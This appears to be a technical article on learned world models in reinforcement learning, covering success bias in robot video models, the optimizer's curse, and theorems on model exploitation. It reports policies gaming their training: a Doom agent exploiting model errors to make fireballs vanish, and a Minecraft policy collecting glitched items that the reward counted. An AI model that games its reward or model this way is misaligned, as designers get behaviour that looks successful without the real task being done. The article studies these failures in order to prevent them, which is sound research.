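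*Counterfactual World Models* applies the condition to learned predictors. A well-trained model gives the correct average outcome of each action if the recordings cover every action it will be queried about, in every state, and if no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. In imagination training, the policy chooses the actions to query, so π_H(a|s) must be greater than 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0. A policy that tries new actions in search of reward can violate this requirement at any step.

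Overlap is the one standard assumption of causal inference that researchers can check directly against the data. This check is fairly easy with a table of patients, where they can count how many people over 70 received each drug. It is much harder with video, because they first have to decide which frames and actions count as the same.

Recordings lack the attempts that people avoid, so recording more of the same people adds few of them. The missing attempts would on average turn out worse than the recorded ones, so a model trained on the recordings tends to predict success too often.

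Besides avoiding actions that fail, people skip some that are tedious or go against habit, and some actions have never occurred to anybody. A few of these may be better than anything in the recordings, and finding them would be one of the main benefits of offline reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that if the data contain no examples from a high-reward region, an algorithm may be unable to discover it. They then assume that the data do cover such regions, on the grounds that nothing can be done otherwise. Neither a useless recipe nor an overlooked good one appears in the recordings, so the recordings can't be used to tell them apart.

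### Similar errors with other causes

World models also make mistakes about things that people do, but too rarely for the network to learn them well. For instance, only 9.5 hours of the footage that Ryu and colleagues sorted leads up to a diamond. More hours from the same players would help with diamonds, but not with mistakes that come from the counterfactual gap, such as those about granite pickaxes.

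Other mistakes build up over time because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. Small errors can grow until the scene becomes incoherent, even if the player only walks. Replaying a recorded sequence of actions in the model will reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on unusual actions. The granite pickaxe, by contrast, could appear in a single step and look perfect.

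Hansen and Wang group errors by where in the model they arise. The tokenizer may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, so the scene is wrong before anything moves. The dynamics model may ignore the action, or a long rollout may take an impossible turn, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. They attribute all three errors to thin coverage in the training data and propose warning signs that need no real trials, such as how much the model's predictions vary when it predicts the same step several times. These signs correlated with the actual errors at a magnitude of about 0.8. They may work less well when the model has wrongly extended a rule, because it could make the same wrong prediction every time, such as a granite pickaxe.

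Recordings of human behaviour can leave out hidden causes, such as what the person knew when choosing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. The recordings include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. Because the opened box always contains the prize, a model trained on these recordings predicts a prize whichever box an agent opens, but an agent choosing blindly would get the frog half the time.

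In symbols, let θ be the position of the prize, a the chosen box and o the result. The model learns

P(o|a) = Σ P(o|θ, a) P(θ|a),

where the sum runs over the two positions. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so P(θ|a) is 1 for the chosen box and the predicted chance of a prize is 1. When the agent makes its own choice, that choice reveals nothing, so P(θ) should replace P(θ|a), which gives a half.

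The expert opens each box in plenty of recordings, so the overlap condition holds. Ortega and colleagues stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity", and that it persists even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events. But as with untried actions, some outcomes are missing, because nobody saw what was in box 1 when the expert opened box 2. Huang and colleagues use a bound that quantifies the resulting uncertainty. The expert opened box 1 in half the cases and always won. In the other half, the contents of box 1 are unknown, so the true chance of a prize there lies between 0.5 and 1. Here it is 0.5.

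Something similar could happen in Minecraft. Suppose a player sees diamonds in a cave wall, walks around for half a minute to find a safe way in, and then tunnels straight to them. Dreamer 4's model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, so when the player starts digging, the context no longer includes the sighting. It shows only a player digging into plain rock and finding diamonds, and the model might learn that this is a good way to find them. Nobody has measured how much this matters in Dreamer 4. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as the screen often does in Minecraft.

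*Counterfactual World Models* uses the word "counterfactual" in a stricter sense. If a boat steers north and an unseen current carries it off course, the counterfactual question is where it would have ended up had it steered east in that same current. A model can't answer this from its data alone, even if the data include thousands of examples of every heading, because no boat ever took two headings through the same current at the same moment. Training a policy requires only the range of outcomes that steering east can have, which full coverage would supply if there were no hidden causes.

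### Two recipes

In an invented example, a player at a crafting table can choose between two recipes for a tool. A recipe's value is the probability that the player ends up with a working tool.

| | Recipe A (proven) | Recipe B (untried) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0 |
| Value predicted by the world model | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probability that a person chooses it | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Suppose the recordings contain 500 visits to this crafting table and nobody tries recipe B in any of them, which has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Recipe A appears often enough for the model to predict it correctly. For recipe B, the model can rely only on what it has learned about recipes in general, and it predicts 0.95. If recipe B really were that good and people were just as reluctant to use it, the same recordings would be just as likely.

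Suppose researchers check the model against how people play. On average, people achieve 0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.7992, and the model predicts 0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.80015. The two figures differ by less than a thousandth, so the researchers would conclude that the model is excellent, although its prediction for recipe B is off by 0.95.

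## Why models trained on demonstrations predict success

A person teaching a robot to pick up an apple repeats the movement until it works, and the failed attempts seldom reach the dataset. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRABENCH* that robot datasets consist mostly of successes, with failures rare, filtered out or missing. In such data, a gripper closes on thousands of objects and lifts nearly all of them. A world model trained on this data may then predict a successful lift for any movement that starts like one, even when the commands would make the gripper drop the apple. This tendency is success bias, which Yang and colleagues call optimism bias.

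Success bias differs from the counterfactual gap, which covers actions that nobody tried, such as making a pickaxe from granite in the Minecraft recordings. Success bias arises when people do try an action but their failures may be left out of the data. Robot operators often pick up apples, for example, and sometimes drop them. More recordings from the same operators would help if they included the drops. The boundary is blurry, since a grip at exactly half the usual strength may be an action that no operator ever chose.

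### How a model learns the wrong odds

Filtering alone can produce the bias. Suppose that a certain kind of attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the dataset keeps every success but only a fraction k of the failures. A model that fits this dataset perfectly learns a success rate of

p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If 60% of attempts succeed and the filter keeps every success but only one failure in ten, about 94% of the attempts left in the dataset are successes, and the model learns to predict success at that rate. More data filtered the same way won't help, because the model's predictions already match the dataset.

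Even without random outcomes, a model can learn to give too little weight to the action. If 99 of 100 recorded lifts succeed, a model that predicts success from the scene alone is wrong once in 100 times. Learning to read grip strength from the motor commands would remove only that one error, so training gives the network little reason to do it. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a product of two factors:

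p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The prior reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual reflects whatever the model has learned about the particular action. If the prior favours success by 99 to 1 and the residual correctly favours failure, but only by 20 to 1, the model still favours success by about 5 to 1.

### Commands that ought to fail

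Yang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, published MiraBench in May 2026 to measure this in robot world models. They start with motor commands that complete a task, such as moving an apple to a crate, and alter them so that the attempt should fail. The opening image stays the same. They use six alterations:

- halving the hand's commands from 40% of the way through, which weakens the grip;
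- cutting those commands to 2% during the carry, which releases the object;
- running the hand a quarter of the sequence ahead of the arm, so that it opens too early;
- shaking both arms during contact;
- turning the wrist joints by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees;
- enlarging the arm's movements by 30%, so that it overshoots.

The benchmark covers twelve model configurations, six that take motor commands and six that take written instructions. The written instructions describe the failure, for example that the robot releases its grip before reaching the crate. Predicting a failure from such a description is much easier than working out from joint positions that an apple will fall.

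A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scores the rollouts. For unaltered commands, it determines from 16 frames whether the robot completed the task. For altered commands, it compares seven late frames with the corresponding frames of the unaltered rollout. If the object is in the same place in most of these pairs, the altered rollout counts as biased. The failure-preservation score is the percentage of altered rollouts that don't count as biased.

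The clearest comparison is of DreamDojo, a robot world model from NVIDIA, before and after extra training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot. Yang and colleagues describe these recordings as mostly successful attempts.

| DreamDojo version | Tasks completed with normal commands (%) | Failures preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| 2 billion parameters, after | 92.0 | 23.1 |
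| 14 billion parameters, before | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The extra training made both models far better at depicting tasks that should succeed but no better at depicting failure. The larger model preserved failures no better than the smaller one. Five of the six configurations that take motor commands preserved fewer than a quarter of the failures. A test that used only the normal commands would not reveal this.

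The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Nearly all the preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, so each is probably based on about 39 pairs of videos. If so, the smaller DreamDojo's fall from 48.7% to 23.1% is a difference of ten videos. The judge also checks whether the object ended up somewhere else, which is not quite the same as checking whether the attempt failed, so a model that put objects in random places would score well. Wan 2.1, a general video model, had the best score, 87.2%, but completed only 58% of the normal tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn that its low bias partly reflects an inability to depict success. Their human ratings, meant to anchor the automatic ones, are inconsistent, with the smaller DreamDojo's bias rate listed as 23.3% in one table and 83.3% in another.

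Yang and colleagues also assume that every altered command would fail. They didn't run these commands on a robot, and a half-strength grip might still hold some apples.

In one of their examples, the recording shows a robot grasping a milk carton and failing to lift it. Wan 2.2, a newer version of the same video model, received the opening image and an instruction saying that the robot attempts the lift "but failed". It generated a successful lift, and the carton looked right in all 16 frames that the judge checked. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward success learned in training. But the Wan models weren't trained on robot data, so the bias can't come from robot demonstrations. It may come from ordinary video, in which people who reach for a carton usually lift it, or the model may have missed the words "but failed".

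### Comparing predictions with what the commands really do

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues supplied the missing ground truth. They ran 1,750 command sequences in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and compared the results with world models' predictions. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The others were demonstrations replayed from a different starting position, slightly altered demonstrations, actions chosen by a trained policy, and feasible actions drawn from the robot's full range of actions.

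A separate network estimated the path of each gripper from the generated video, and the score measured how far this path was from the simulated one. On the simulator's own videos, the network's estimates were off by only 3.3 millimetres on average. Videos with broken arms, vanishing grippers or similar faults received a fixed penalty instead.

Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse when tested outside those demonstrations. Their error rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. In some videos the scene became incoherent, while in others the robot moved realistically but did not follow its commands.

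This is evidence that the models give too little weight to actions, which is one of the two parts of success bias. The score tracks the gripper, not the object, so it doesn't measure how often the models turned a failed grasp into a successful one. Chen and colleagues give one example of this, in which a policy tried to pick up a cup and empty it into a bin. In the simulator, the cup and its contents stayed where they were. Given the same commands, the world model showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring.

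WorldSync addresses this problem by training the video model on all the kinds of commands listed above, including those that fail, along with a few real demonstrations to keep the images realistic. It also attaches a small network that must infer the gripper's movement from the video model's internal features, without access to the commands. This pushes the video model to represent the movement properly, and the small network can be discarded after training.

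The third part trains on pairs of runs, A and B, that start from the same scene with different commands. Like many diffusion models, WorldSync learns to predict the direction between the clean video x and the noise ε, here written ε − x. If both runs use the same noise, it cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other:

(ε − x_A) − (ε − x_B) = x_B − x_A

Training therefore minimises

‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²

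where v_A and v_B are the model's predictions. A model that ignores the commands makes the same prediction for both runs, and its loss is then the whole difference between the two real outcomes. Success can't be the safe answer to both when one run lifts the cup and the other misses it.

On ten tasks, the broader data alone cut a basic model's error by 25%, from 0.0352 to 0.0264. Adding both training techniques lowered it to 0.0193. The data may matter most, since DreamDojo scored 0.0237 on the full test when Chen and colleagues gave it the same broad data, close to the 0.0234 for WorldSync without extra robot pretraining.

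### Better predictions, better policies

Chen and colleagues then used the models to improve policies by adapting VLAW, a procedure that alternates between updating the world model and the policy. The simulated task was to empty a cup into a bin. In each round of this task, the current policy made 30 attempts, and the world model's training included both the successes and the failures. The policy and the model then produced 3,000 imagined rollouts. Filters removed those that made little progress or whose motion didn't match the commands, and the policy learned to copy the rest, along with demonstrations and its own successful attempts.

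The comparison model was Ctrl-World, which had learned from expert demonstrations. Both policies began at 52% success. The policy trained with WorldSync reached 57% after one round and 65% after two, while the one trained with Ctrl-World reached 54% and then 57%. In the first round, 553 of WorldSync's rollouts passed the filters, compared with 452 of Ctrl-World's. In the second, the counts were 365 and 323. Each success rate comes from 100 test episodes, so the final eight-point gap could be due to chance.

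The real robots give firmer evidence. Each figure below comes from 25 trials.

| Task | Rounds | Before (%) | With Ctrl-World (%) | With WorldSync (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 2 | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| Packing a box | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 1 | 76 | 84 | 96 |
| Putting pens in a holder | 1 | 72 | 64 | 88 |

Across the four tasks, the original policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials, those improved with Ctrl-World in 61, and those improved with WorldSync in 78. The demonstration-trained model, Ctrl-World, barely helped, even with some of the policy's own failures added to its training data. It can also make a policy worse. In an earlier attempt to reproduce VLAW with Ctrl-World on another simulated task, success fell from 59% to 14% in two rounds, so Chen and colleagues changed how they filtered the rollouts.

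WorldSync and Ctrl-World differ in architecture, training data, and training technique. The results support using a model that follows actions better, but they don't show which of these differences produced the gain.

### A model that does generate failures

Not every study finds that a model trained on demonstrations predicts only success. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Prophet, a world model, first on recordings of many robots and then on particular settings. For one of these settings, BRIDGE, they used only the successful demonstrations from a large collection of robot manipulation recordings. They report that Prophet still generated realistic failures on BRIDGE tasks, with the robot stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it.

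The evidence is a set of example videos, with no comparison to real runs of the same commands. The videos therefore show that Prophet can depict failure, but not how reliably it does so when the commands would fail in reality.

Zhang and colleagues also used Prophet to train policies, and this gives some indirect support. They generated rollouts in groups of eight and scored each as a success or a failure. The training signal for a rollout with score R was

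(R − group average) / group standard deviation,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If Prophet had rendered all eight attempts as successes, every signal would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The policies did improve, with reported gains of 24% to 30% on real robots, so the judge must have marked some rollouts as failures. It could have marked some of them down for poor images, however, and a noisy signal can still improve a policy.

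### Can both findings be right?

Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Zhang and colleagues show that models can predict failures, while Yang and colleagues estimate how often models predict failure when they should. The smaller DreamDojo preserved 23.1% of failures after its extra training, which is enough to provide many realistic examples. Yang and colleagues also show one commercial model, Happy Horse, rendering a clear failure in one episode and ignoring the altered commands in another.

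Models probably also predict a failure more accurately when it is visible in the robot's movement. If the commands stop an arm ten centimetres short of a cup, the model only has to draw the arm in the right place and leave the cup where it is. If they halve the grip strength, the arm moves as usual and the model has to predict that the cup will slip. The failures that Zhang and colleagues describe, such as missed grasps and contorted arms, are mostly visible in the movement. The human ratings in MiraBench fit this explanation only partly. Raters found some degree of bias in 66% of the weak-grip videos and 35% of the tilted-wrist ones, which is consistent with it, but also in 73% of those in which the arm overshot, an error that is easy to see.

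Differences in pretraining could be another reason. Prophet and DreamDojo both started from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video model, but Prophet then trained on more than 31 million sampled robot trajectories, including recordings of people playing with a robot arm. Play has no set goal, so there is less reason to discard a clip in which something falls over. DreamDojo trained mainly on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, which contains no robot commands. Prophet may therefore have learned more about what particular commands do before it was tuned on successes. Running MiraBench's altered commands both in Prophet and on a robot would test this.

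### Two guards in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4's recordings are less biased toward success than robot demonstrations, because the players were mostly just playing and the recordings include their failures. But its second training phase could still have introduced success bias, because in that phase the policy learns only from clips in which the player completed a task. This makes sense for a policy, which should copy successful players.

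Hafner and colleagues apply the dynamics model's loss only to clips sampled uniformly from all the play. Training it on the selected clips would have the same effect as filtering out failed demonstrations. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of cave wall exposes a diamond once in 100 tries, and that the selection drops 99 of every 100 clips in which it doesn't. By the formula above, the model would learn that the wall hides a diamond half the time. A policy practising in this model would learn to dig there, but in the real game it would find a diamond only once in 100 tries. The odds are distorted because the clips are chosen by their outcome. Choosing every clip in which a player dug into such a wall, whatever was behind it, would leave the odds unchanged.

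The other guard is to hide task labels such as "mine diamond" from the dynamics model. During training, these labels reflect what the player went on to achieve, so a dynamics model that received them would learn that "mine diamond" means a diamond is about to appear. In imagination training, the agent would receive the same label before it had done anything to earn a diamond, and the model might generate one behind the nearest wall, rewarding the policy for digging anywhere. Hiding the labels ensures that the task can affect the predicted future only through the actions the policy chooses.

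Hiding the label doesn't make uniform sampling unnecessary, because a model trained on clips selected for success would still learn odds of success that are too high. Uniform sampling alone would still let the model infer a clip's ending from its label. Hafner and colleagues' published experiments don't measure how much either precaution matters.

Robot world models often lack the second guard. The models that Chen and colleagues study receive a written instruction along with the motor commands. When nearly every clip labelled "stack the cups" ends with stacked cups, the instruction strongly suggests how the clip will end. Removing the instruction would be easy, but the first guard is harder to copy because uniform sampling can only keep failures that somebody recorded.

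## How a policy exploits its model's errors

In the invented example of the two recipes, a policy trained inside the world model will always choose the useless recipe B, because the model rates it above recipe A. The policy then succeeds 95% of the time in the model and never in the game.

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the world model because of the model's errors, but performs badly in reality. Training makes an action more likely when its predicted return is high, even if that return comes from an error, so a policy can exploit errors without detecting them.

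### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A policy that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that is overestimated, even when the estimates have no bias towards success. Suppose 100 options are all worth the same, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest estimate will be 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the option that looks best will seem about 0.25 better than it is.

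Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. If V is the true value of each option and V̂ its estimate, and every estimate is right on average, then

E[max V̂] ≥ max E[V̂] = max V.

The left side is the value the chooser expects from the winning option, and the right side is the most any option can deliver. The gap widens slowly as the number of options grows. Going from 100 options to a million would raise it from 0.25 to about 0.49.

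Real differences between the options shrink the gap, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for a choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When each is better than the next by one standard deviation, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper reported that disappointment as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

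If all the options are equally good, choosing an overestimated one does no harm, though the result will be worse than predicted. The curse becomes harmful when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose that 90 familiar options are each worth 0.8, with estimates typically off by 0.02, and 10 untried options are each worth 0.5, with estimates typically off by 0.3. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 among the familiar options and about 0.96 among the untried ones. An untried option will have the highest estimate overall nearly three times in four, and the chooser will then get 0.5 instead of 0.8, even though no estimate was biased.

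A policy trained in imagination is in much the same position. The model is accurate about actions people often took and unreliable about the rest, so its highest predictions tend to be for the actions with the least data. Success bias makes this worse by skewing the errors towards overestimates. Underestimates do less visible harm. If the model wrongly predicts that a good action will fail, the policy avoids it, and researchers lose an opportunity without seeing a false score.

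Training also repeats this selection many times. Each update moves the policy slightly towards situations the model overrates, so the next batch of rollouts visits them more often. An error that a random player would meet once in ten thousand steps can end up in every rollout.

### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case is in *World Models* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

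Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played by a policy that chose its actions at random. One network learned to compress each image to 64 numbers. A second, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a separate policy, a linear formula with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, using an evolutionary algorithm that tested many variants inside the world model and favoured those that survived longest.

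In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither is possible in Doom. The world model had learned only roughly how monsters and fireballs behave (it couldn't keep track of the number of monsters), and certain movements led it to predict a future without fireballs.

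Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their policy had an unusual advantage because it received the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model generates the future, along with the compressed image. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Dreamer 4's policy also reads the internal features of the network that generates its world, but nobody has measured whether this makes the model's errors easier to exploit.

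To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model more random. The model predicts a weighted mixture of possible futures, and a temperature setting, τ, controls how it samples from them. At a low temperature it nearly always samples the most likely future, and raising the temperature makes unlikely futures more common. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of the real Doom level.

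| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives 210 steps in Doom, so the two agents with almost perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The best agent in Doom was trained in a model where it survived less than half the maximum time. That agent also beat the leading entry on the public scoreboard, which averaged 820 steps.

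Part of the explanation is that fireballs are rare. The usual formula for a temperature τ raises the weight of each possible future to the power 1/τ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a future with a new fireball has a weight of 10% and one without has 90%, the chance of the fireball is 13% at a temperature of 1.15, but about one in 3.5 billion at 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber found that at 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so a policy trained there could survive without learning to dodge.

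Randomness also spoils tricks that depend on a precise response from the model. If an exact sequence of steps makes a fireball vanish, extra noise will make the sequence sometimes fail, so keeping well clear of fireballs becomes the better strategy. But too much noise makes the simulated game so hard that the agent learns less, as the last row of the table shows. Ha and Schmidhuber tune the temperature, and they could identify 1.15 as the best value in the table only because they could test every agent in the real game.

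None of this data came from people, so exploitation can happen without human recordings. A random policy has some chance of taking any action in any situation it reaches, which removes one of the two causes of the counterfactual gap. The other cause remains because the random policy dies after about six seconds, so it reaches few of the situations that a skilled player does. Ha and Schmidhuber say such failures usually happen because the policy visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

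### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The phrase "model exploitation" became common after the Doom experiment, although researchers had described the problem since at least the 1990s. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it a formal definition based on comparing two policies. Let J(π) be the average discounted return of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its average return in the world model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

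J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In words, one policy scores higher in reality and the other scores higher in the model. This definition depends only on how the policies rank. A model that overestimates every policy's score by the same amount is therefore safe under it, because the policy that scores best in the model is also the best in reality.

The main theorem states that such a reversal is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It sets aside two special cases, one in which all policies score the same and one in which the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does. The argument has four steps:

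1. A policy is a list of probabilities, and changing them slightly changes the return smoothly, both in reality and in the model.
2. For any policy, there is therefore a direction of change that improves the real return fastest, and another that improves the predicted return fastest.
3. If these two directions differ, even by one degree, some small change raises the predicted return while lowering the real one. A small step along it and a small step back give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.
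4. The only escape is for the two directions to agree at every policy, and then the model and reality rank all policies identically.

The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all its slight variations. It still applies if only good policies are kept, because it holds for the set of all policies within a given distance of the best return, however small that distance is. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't cover a short list of policies, so a model may well rank ten saved versions of a policy correctly, although the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this.

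### The relation to reward hacking

The definition is modeled on one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In their definition, the world stays the same, but the intended reward function and the one used in training rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

*AI Finds A Way* describes a case from OpenAI's Minecraft project, in which researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning in the real game. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. It can't be used, but the reward function counted it. The policy learned to collect these items instead of making a crafting table, so it never progressed to a pickaxe. Further practice in the real game would not have corrected this,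 because the policy was already being rewarded for it there. A pickaxe made from granite, by contrast, exists only in the world model, so a single attempt in the real game would expose the mistake.

Mathematically, every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. Suppose that reality prefers policy π and the model prefers π′. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s in the real environment, and define a new reward

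R′(s, a) = F_π′(s, a) − F_π(s, a).

This gives a positive reward for whatever π′ does more often than π. π′ therefore outscores π by the sum of the squared differences, Σ (F_π′ − F_π)², which is always positive. π still scores higher under the true reward, so the two rewards meet the definition of hacking, with no world model involved.

Not every case of reward hacking can be reproduced by a model error. Suppose the true reward gives 1 for pressing the left button and the mistaken reward gives 1 for pressing the right. The two rewards rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, which is reward hacking. No error about what the buttons do could produce this reversal, because the reward depends only on which button the policy presses.

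The construction is mostly of theoretical use, because nobody would write down the reward R′ and finding it requires an exploiting pair of policies. It explains why the same theorem covers both problems, but in practice one needs a better reward and the other needs better predictions.

### How much damage an error can do

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's score for a policy can be from the real one. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that predicted rewards are off by at most ε_R, and that the predicted probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε_T. The distance ε_T adds up the differences over all possible next states, so a model that puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place has an ε_T of 0.02. For every policy and starting state, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness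 Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The last term contains a square because a longer horizon has more steps at which a prediction can be wrong, and more later rewards that each wrong prediction can spoil. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, perfect reward predictions and an ε_T of 0.02, the bound is 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.0001) = 99. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

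Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is too pessimistic, because its proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step without limit. After 101 steps, it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much of the probability the model still has right, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps. This gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

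or 49.7 in the same example. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, as they prove with a world in which the agent stays in a rewarding state for ever and a model in which it has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a worthless one. With Dreamer's γ of 0.997, the highest possible return is 333. The old bound allows an error of 1,108, and the new one an error of 256.

A policy trained in the model can fall short of the best possible policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy by the full bound and overestimate the selected policy by the same amount. In the example with γ = 0.99, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100.

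*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the improved lemma to derive a safe planning horizon. It ignores small reversals and counts only those in which reality and the model each prefer their favourite by more than ε. For such a reversal, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so it must misjudge at least one of them by more than ε. If the lemma rules out errors that large, it also rules out the reversal. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any state and for any action. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, is at most

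H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a δ of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, which is the maximum reward for one step, H is 11 steps. Dreamer's effective horizon is 333 steps. At that horizon, the formula would require δ to be below about 0.0003, even if researchers accepted reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return.

That requirement covers every action in every state, including actions that nobody would take. A world model that confidently generates a granite pickaxe has a δ close to 1, and the safe horizon drops to 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of 1, however well the model predicts everything else. A second version of the lemma, given in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), avoids this by splitting the error into the model's error on the behaviour in its data and the distance between the new policy and the policy that produced those data. The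 second part is a reason to keep a trained policy close to human behaviour.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a different lesson from Lobel and Parr. It argues that because nobody can tighten the bound further, improvements have to come from the objective used to train the model.

### What this means for the trained policy

The theorem on reversals proves that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. It doesn't show that training will end at either policy, or that the difference between them is large enough to matter. The two policies in the proof differ by a tiny step, and the loss from preferring the wrong one may also be tiny. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a serious safety concern in practice. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent,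 so they don't cover robots or a Minecraft player who sees one screen at a time.

The paper's small examples show that the size of a model's errors is only loosely related to the harm they do. The examples use a world with three states, a γ of 0.9 and a highest possible return of 10, and compare policies that differ in a single number. One model misplaces up to 81% of the probability, but its largest reversal is 0.66, far below the 8.79 that the bound allows. Another misplaces less, up to 64%, but has a larger reversal of 4.35. A third misplaces up to 14% and ranks all the policies correctly.

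Robot experiments also show that a model that often misranks action sequences can still be useful. In *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the basic world model ranked a failed sequence above a successful one in about 29% of pairs on simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning in that model still raised success on four real-robot tasks by 8 percentage points over the starting policy. Training the model further to match the outcomes of recorded rollouts reduced the share of misranked pairs to 15% and increased the real-robot gain to 20 points.

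Dreamer 4 likewise made more iron pickaxes after practising in a model that generates impossible ones. The low-temperature Doom agents, however, did no better than chance. The theorem applies to any imperfect model, so researchers can't use it to distinguish useful models from useless ones. To do that, they have to estimate the real return and check whether it improves in the direction that training actually moves the policy.

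### Exploitation and accumulating error

Small errors also add up over a long rollout, even if no policy was trained in the model. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability per step, Lobel and Parr's formula guarantees that at least 85% is still in the right place after 16 steps, but guarantees only 5% after 300. These errors can make the predicted score too high or too low. It may be too low, for example, if a blurred scene hides an object that the robot has picked up.

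Exploitation depends on training, and it pushes the predicted score up. One way to separate the two is to measure the gap between model and reality,

G(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π),

for the policy before and after imagination training, with rollouts of the same length. A gap that was already there comes from accumulated error, success bias or some other general fault. If the gap grows during training, the policy has moved towards situations that the model overrates.

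By this test, the rows of the Doom table with the largest gaps are poor examples of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap is almost 1,900 steps, but the monsters in that model never fire, so an untrained policy would survive just as long and have nearly the same gap. The vanishing fireballs of the early experiments are a better example, because the outcome there depended on how the agent moved. Ha and Schmidhuber list no score for a random policy inside the model, so we can't calculate how much the gap grew for the other rows.

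In practice, the two problems make each other worse. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a world model, describes how errors build up early in a long rollout until the model generates a success that the same commands would not produce in reality. The policy then trains towards that false success. *WoVR* therefore starts rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, such as contact with an object, so errors have fewer steps to build up.

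Training the policy can also change where the world model's errors accumulate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that rollouts in imagination training follow the current policy, so errors compound along the paths it chooses. Those paths can shift as the policy trains, whereas the errors in a fixed set of generated videos stay the same. A model that passed a test on 300-step rollouts of the cloned policy may therefore fail on 300-step rollouts of a later version of the policy.

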